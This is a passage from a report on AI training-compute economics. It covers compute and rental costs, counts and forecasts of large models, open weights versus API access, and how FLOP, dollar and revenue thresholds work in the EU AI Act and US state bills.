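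A rough comparison uses Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and the 1.39-fold gain in price-performance. Each year, the fixed budget then buys 3.9 times as much effective compute as the year before, and the growing budget buys 14 times as much. The gap in loss between the two developers peaks after about 3.4 years, at 24% of the avoidable loss they both started with, and falls to 11% after ten years.

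Spending by the leading AI companies has kept growing so far. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so training budgets may be growing at a different rate.

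The MIT calculation already includes fast growth in spending. Raising the growth rate from 3.6 to 4 times a year moves the peak gap from 24% to 25% and hardly changes its date. Spending also can't keep growing that fast. Even at 3.6 times a year, a company that spent $1 billion on a run today would have to spend over $300 trillion on a run ten years from now, more than the world economy produces in a year.

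A stronger objection, which Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge, is that a small difference in loss can matter a great deal when models compete directly. They are also unsure whether their results hold for models that learn from synthetic or specially chosen data and acquire skills beyond those in human text. Small and large models' scores must eventually converge on a benchmark with a maximum score, but that may only mean that the test has become too easy.

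The calculation also assumes that better methods help every budget equally. In later work, Gundlach, Fogelson and others found that the largest gains appear mainly in large training runs. If so, a $1,000 run improves more slowly than the calculation assumes.

The rise in rents also slowed small developers' progress. In the year to October 2026, a fixed budget for rented chips became worth only about 1.7 times as much, instead of 3.9 times. In the rough calculation, the avoidable loss of a model trained on that budget would have fallen by 8% instead of 19%.

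The convergence argument is most convincing for tasks that need only a good enough model, such as filtering spam. It is much weaker as a prediction that a small developer will soon rival the leaders at tasks that only the newest models can do.

### Who built models like GPT-3

Other developers trained similar models once GPT-3's method was public. By September 2022 there were at least 13 publicly known GPT-3-like models, meaning text-predicting models that use all their parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. The table lists some of them, with approximate dates for the end of training.

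| Model | Developer | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 |
| HyperClova | Naver, a large South Korean internet company | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | June 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | July 2021 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, a large Chinese technology company | July 2021 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with a state-sponsored laboratory | September 2021 |
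| PaLM | Google | November 2021 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 |
| BLOOM | Hugging Face and partners, with French state funding | July 2022 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, with the start-up Zhipu AI | August 2022 |

Every developer was either a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, or a partnership that included one. No university, very small company or independent group seems to have developed such a model alone. AI21 Labs came closest to being a small developer. It had raised a reported $34.5 million before announcing its model, so a run costing a few million dollars was a large financial risk.

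The independent group EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but did not succeed. Using chips that CoreWeave provided for free, it finished a 20-billion-parameter model in January 2022 that took about 9.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than a third of GPT-3's compute. Sid Black, who did most of the work, said the group lacked compute more than skill, which supports the idea that cost was the main barrier for groups like this one.

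Money does not explain the timing at the largest companies. Google could have paid for such a run before OpenAI did, yet it took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, while DeepMind did so within seven. DeepMind had already started to build larger language models, and GPT-3 gave the project a further push. A former Google engineer who had worked with language models doubted that they were a priority for the company at the time.

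Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 itself, came 23 months after the original. That delay is a poor guide to how fast models spread today, because developers now know that large language models are useful and much of the software for training them is free.

### Counts of larger models

The number of models at GPT-3's scale has grown quickly. Epoch AI counted 11 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and 81 in 2024. By May 2025 the total was at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Of those, 156 met the Epoch AI database's standard for "notable" models, which a model can meet by having, for example, many citations, many users or a high training cost.

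The researcher who guessed at the tenfold increase in 2022 also allowed for the shortage of skilled people, and expected about 20 more developers to build GPT-3-like models by August 2024. That now looks too low, because even including the developers who had already built one, the total would have been roughly 30, and each would have had to train about ten of the 324 models.

Far fewer organisations have gone beyond 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above that level, from 12 developers.

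| Developer | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu AI | 2 each |
| NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei, Aramco | 1 each |

Three companies account for 19 of the 33 models. Seven of the developers are American, three are Chinese, one is French, and one is Saudi.

The total is uncertain. Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 compute estimates as high-precision, and one of those is for a Meta model that was still in training. It inferred several others from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also found 22 models that are probably below the threshold but could be above it.

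### Forecasts to 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. The counts in the table are cumulative.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, median and range | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, median and range |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
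| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They start with the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assign 30–40% of it to training released models. They then divide this compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

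Their ranges include the actual counts for every year from 2020 to 2023, but this is a fairly weak test because they used the same years to set up the model. The 33 models Epoch AI had found by mid-2025 are consistent with the forecast for the end of that year.

Epoch AI's own forecast is similar, at around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used independent data.

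Neither forecast includes the number of developers. If the same 12 companies each released about three models a year above 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly OpenAI's rate so far, they would reach Kumar and Manning's median of 165 models by the end of 2028 without any newcomers. At the mid-2025 ratio of 2.75 models per developer, 165 models would mean 60 developers. The true number will probably be between 12 and 60, since some companies will join and the established ones will keep releasing models.

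The number of models above a given compute level keeps rising even if investment stalls. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, the cost of the largest training cluster levels off at $30 billion and only about three models a year come close to the largest run. There are still 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, because as the largest runs grow far beyond that threshold, smaller runs can exceed it too.

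### Cheaper compute or larger budgets

The power law gives a rough way to separate the two causes. We can use it to calculate how steep the distribution would have to be for cheaper compute alone to explain the growth in the number of models if budgets had stayed constant.

Epoch AI's count of models at GPT-3's scale rose 7.4-fold between 2020 and 2024, while the rental cost of the compute fell by a factor of 8. Cheaper compute alone could explain that rise with an exponent of about 1, which is not very steep. The count of notable models alone rose from 2 in 2020 to 54 in 2023, which would need an exponent of about 2. Budgets also grew over these years, so cheaper compute may not have been the whole cause, but it could account for much of the increase.

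Cheaper compute alone clearly does not explain the growth in the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which rose from four at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later. Over about the same period, falling H100 rents cut the price of that compute by a factor of only about 1.5. For that price cut to produce six times as many models, the exponent would have to be about 4.5, more than twice the higher value in the illustration. Most of the growth must have come from developers deciding to spend more and from the same developers releasing several models.

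The largest runs show the same pattern. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in these runs has grown 4.6-fold a year, while investment in the clusters used for them has grown about threefold a year. Better chips and longer runs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. On a log scale, spending accounts for roughly 70% of the growth.

Events in 2026 also suggest that budgets matter more than compute prices at this scale. H100 contract prices rose about 40% between October 2025 and April 2026. That April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. If cheaper compute were the main reason models reach this level, the price rise should have held these runs back.

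A smaller organisation, such as a university with a fixed grant, benefits only from lower prices and better methods, but in 2026 the price of compute rose.

### Using someone else's model

An organisation that only wants to use a capability often doesn't need to train a model. It can pay a developer for access, usually through an API, which lets its software send requests to the model. Or it can download a model's weights, the parameter values learned in training, and run the model itself.

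Using a model through an API or obtaining its weights can be much faster than retraining it. OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an API in 2020, about two years before Meta published its replication. Meta gave researchers access to the replication's weights on request, so they did not have to repeat its $1.98 million training run.

Repeating Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $85 million at October 2026 rents, which very few people or organisations could afford. But the weights are free to download, and in 8-bit form they take up about 405 gigabytes, which fits in the combined memory of eight H100s. Renting those eight GPUs costs about $22 an hour, so millions of people and organisations could afford to run the model for an afternoon.

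In late 2024, almost half of the models above 10²³ FLOP had downloadable weights, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*. Most of these downloadable models were between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the largest private models. Downloading therefore spread GPT-3's level of capability very widely, but spread the capabilities of the newest models less.

With an API, the developer can charge for each use, refuse harmful requests and cut off a customer. Releasing weights gives up that control permanently. Pilz and colleagues point out that outside researchers can then examine the model freely and anyone can misuse it. Theft would also give others a model without retraining, and they expect that competitors, governments or major terrorist groups might try to steal one.

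The cost of retraining still matters when the developers of a capable model withhold its weights. Others then have to train their own model, and the capability cost largely determines how long that takes. Withholding the weights delays the spread of a dangerous ability but does not prevent it, because compute efficiency keeps improving.

The rental cost also matters to those who need to train their own model even when a free one performs just as well. A government may not want an important service to depend on a foreign company that could raise its prices or withdraw access. A researcher who wants to know how the training text affects a model has to train one from scratch.

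### Thresholds in law

Some laws impose extra duties on developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold. A threshold set in FLOP covers more developers as compute gets cheaper, while the amount of compute that a dollar threshold represents changes with the market price.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

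The table shows what it costs to cross 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and how much compute $100 million buys. It uses the same H100 prices and assumptions as the earlier tables.

| Date | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $21 million | $214 million | 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $14 million | $140 million | 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
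| October 2025 | $12 million | $119 million | 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| March 2026 | $17 million | $165 million | 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Mid-October 2026 | $19 million | $192 million | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

After rental prices rose in 2026, fewer new developers than a year earlier could afford to train a model above the EU's compute threshold. Companies with growing budgets could still afford to, and models already above the threshold remained above it.

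European governments were already worried about how many models the threshold would cover. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it and giving developers a way to contest the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among that year's priorities, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change.

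The number of models above the line differs from the number the law covers. Kumar and Manning note that some models are never offered in the EU and that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. Companies that modify someone else's model could also have duties, which would increase the number.

A threshold in FLOP also becomes a poorer measure of capability as training methods improve. DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best models at the end of 2024, yet its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A higher threshold would reduce the burden on regulators but miss more such models, unless the Commission designated them individually.

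California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if the training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud compute at the start of training, so later price changes would not have affected a model's status. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have remained.

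The dollar test would have exempted more runs as prices fell. If the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP had kept falling by 34% a year after October 2025, it would have been about $79 million a year later instead of rising to $192 million, and a run just above the compute threshold would have been exempt.

For some runs, the price rise would have determined whether the law applied. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP in FP8 on H100s would have cost about $82 million in October 2025 and $131 million in October 2026. The law would have covered this run only at the 2026 price, even though the model and its risks would have been the same at either price.

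"Average market prices" is also a vague standard. At SemiAnalysis' composite index price of $2.84 for October 2025, the FP8 run would already have cost about $137 million. A developer could have found the model exempt using one-year contract prices but covered using the index. The bill left the assessment to the developer and required only that it be reasonable.

Later US state laws moved away from compute prices. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million compute-cost test, but amendments agreed at its signing in December 2025 replaced this with a revenue test like California's.

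A revenue test does not depend on GPU rental prices. Higher prices still make it harder for a company to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but they can't bring an otherwise identical run into the law's scope. The drawback of a revenue test is that a small company with a very capable model can avoid the heavier duties.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run. A threshold covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one so far would include a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Regulators' workload would stay steady, and a general change in compute prices would matter little if it affected the large developers similarly. But once the leaders had moved far enough ahead, the threshold would stop covering new models at a given level of compute, even if those models were as dangerous as before. Whether that is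 acceptable depends on whether the risk comes from a model's capabilities or from its lead over other models.
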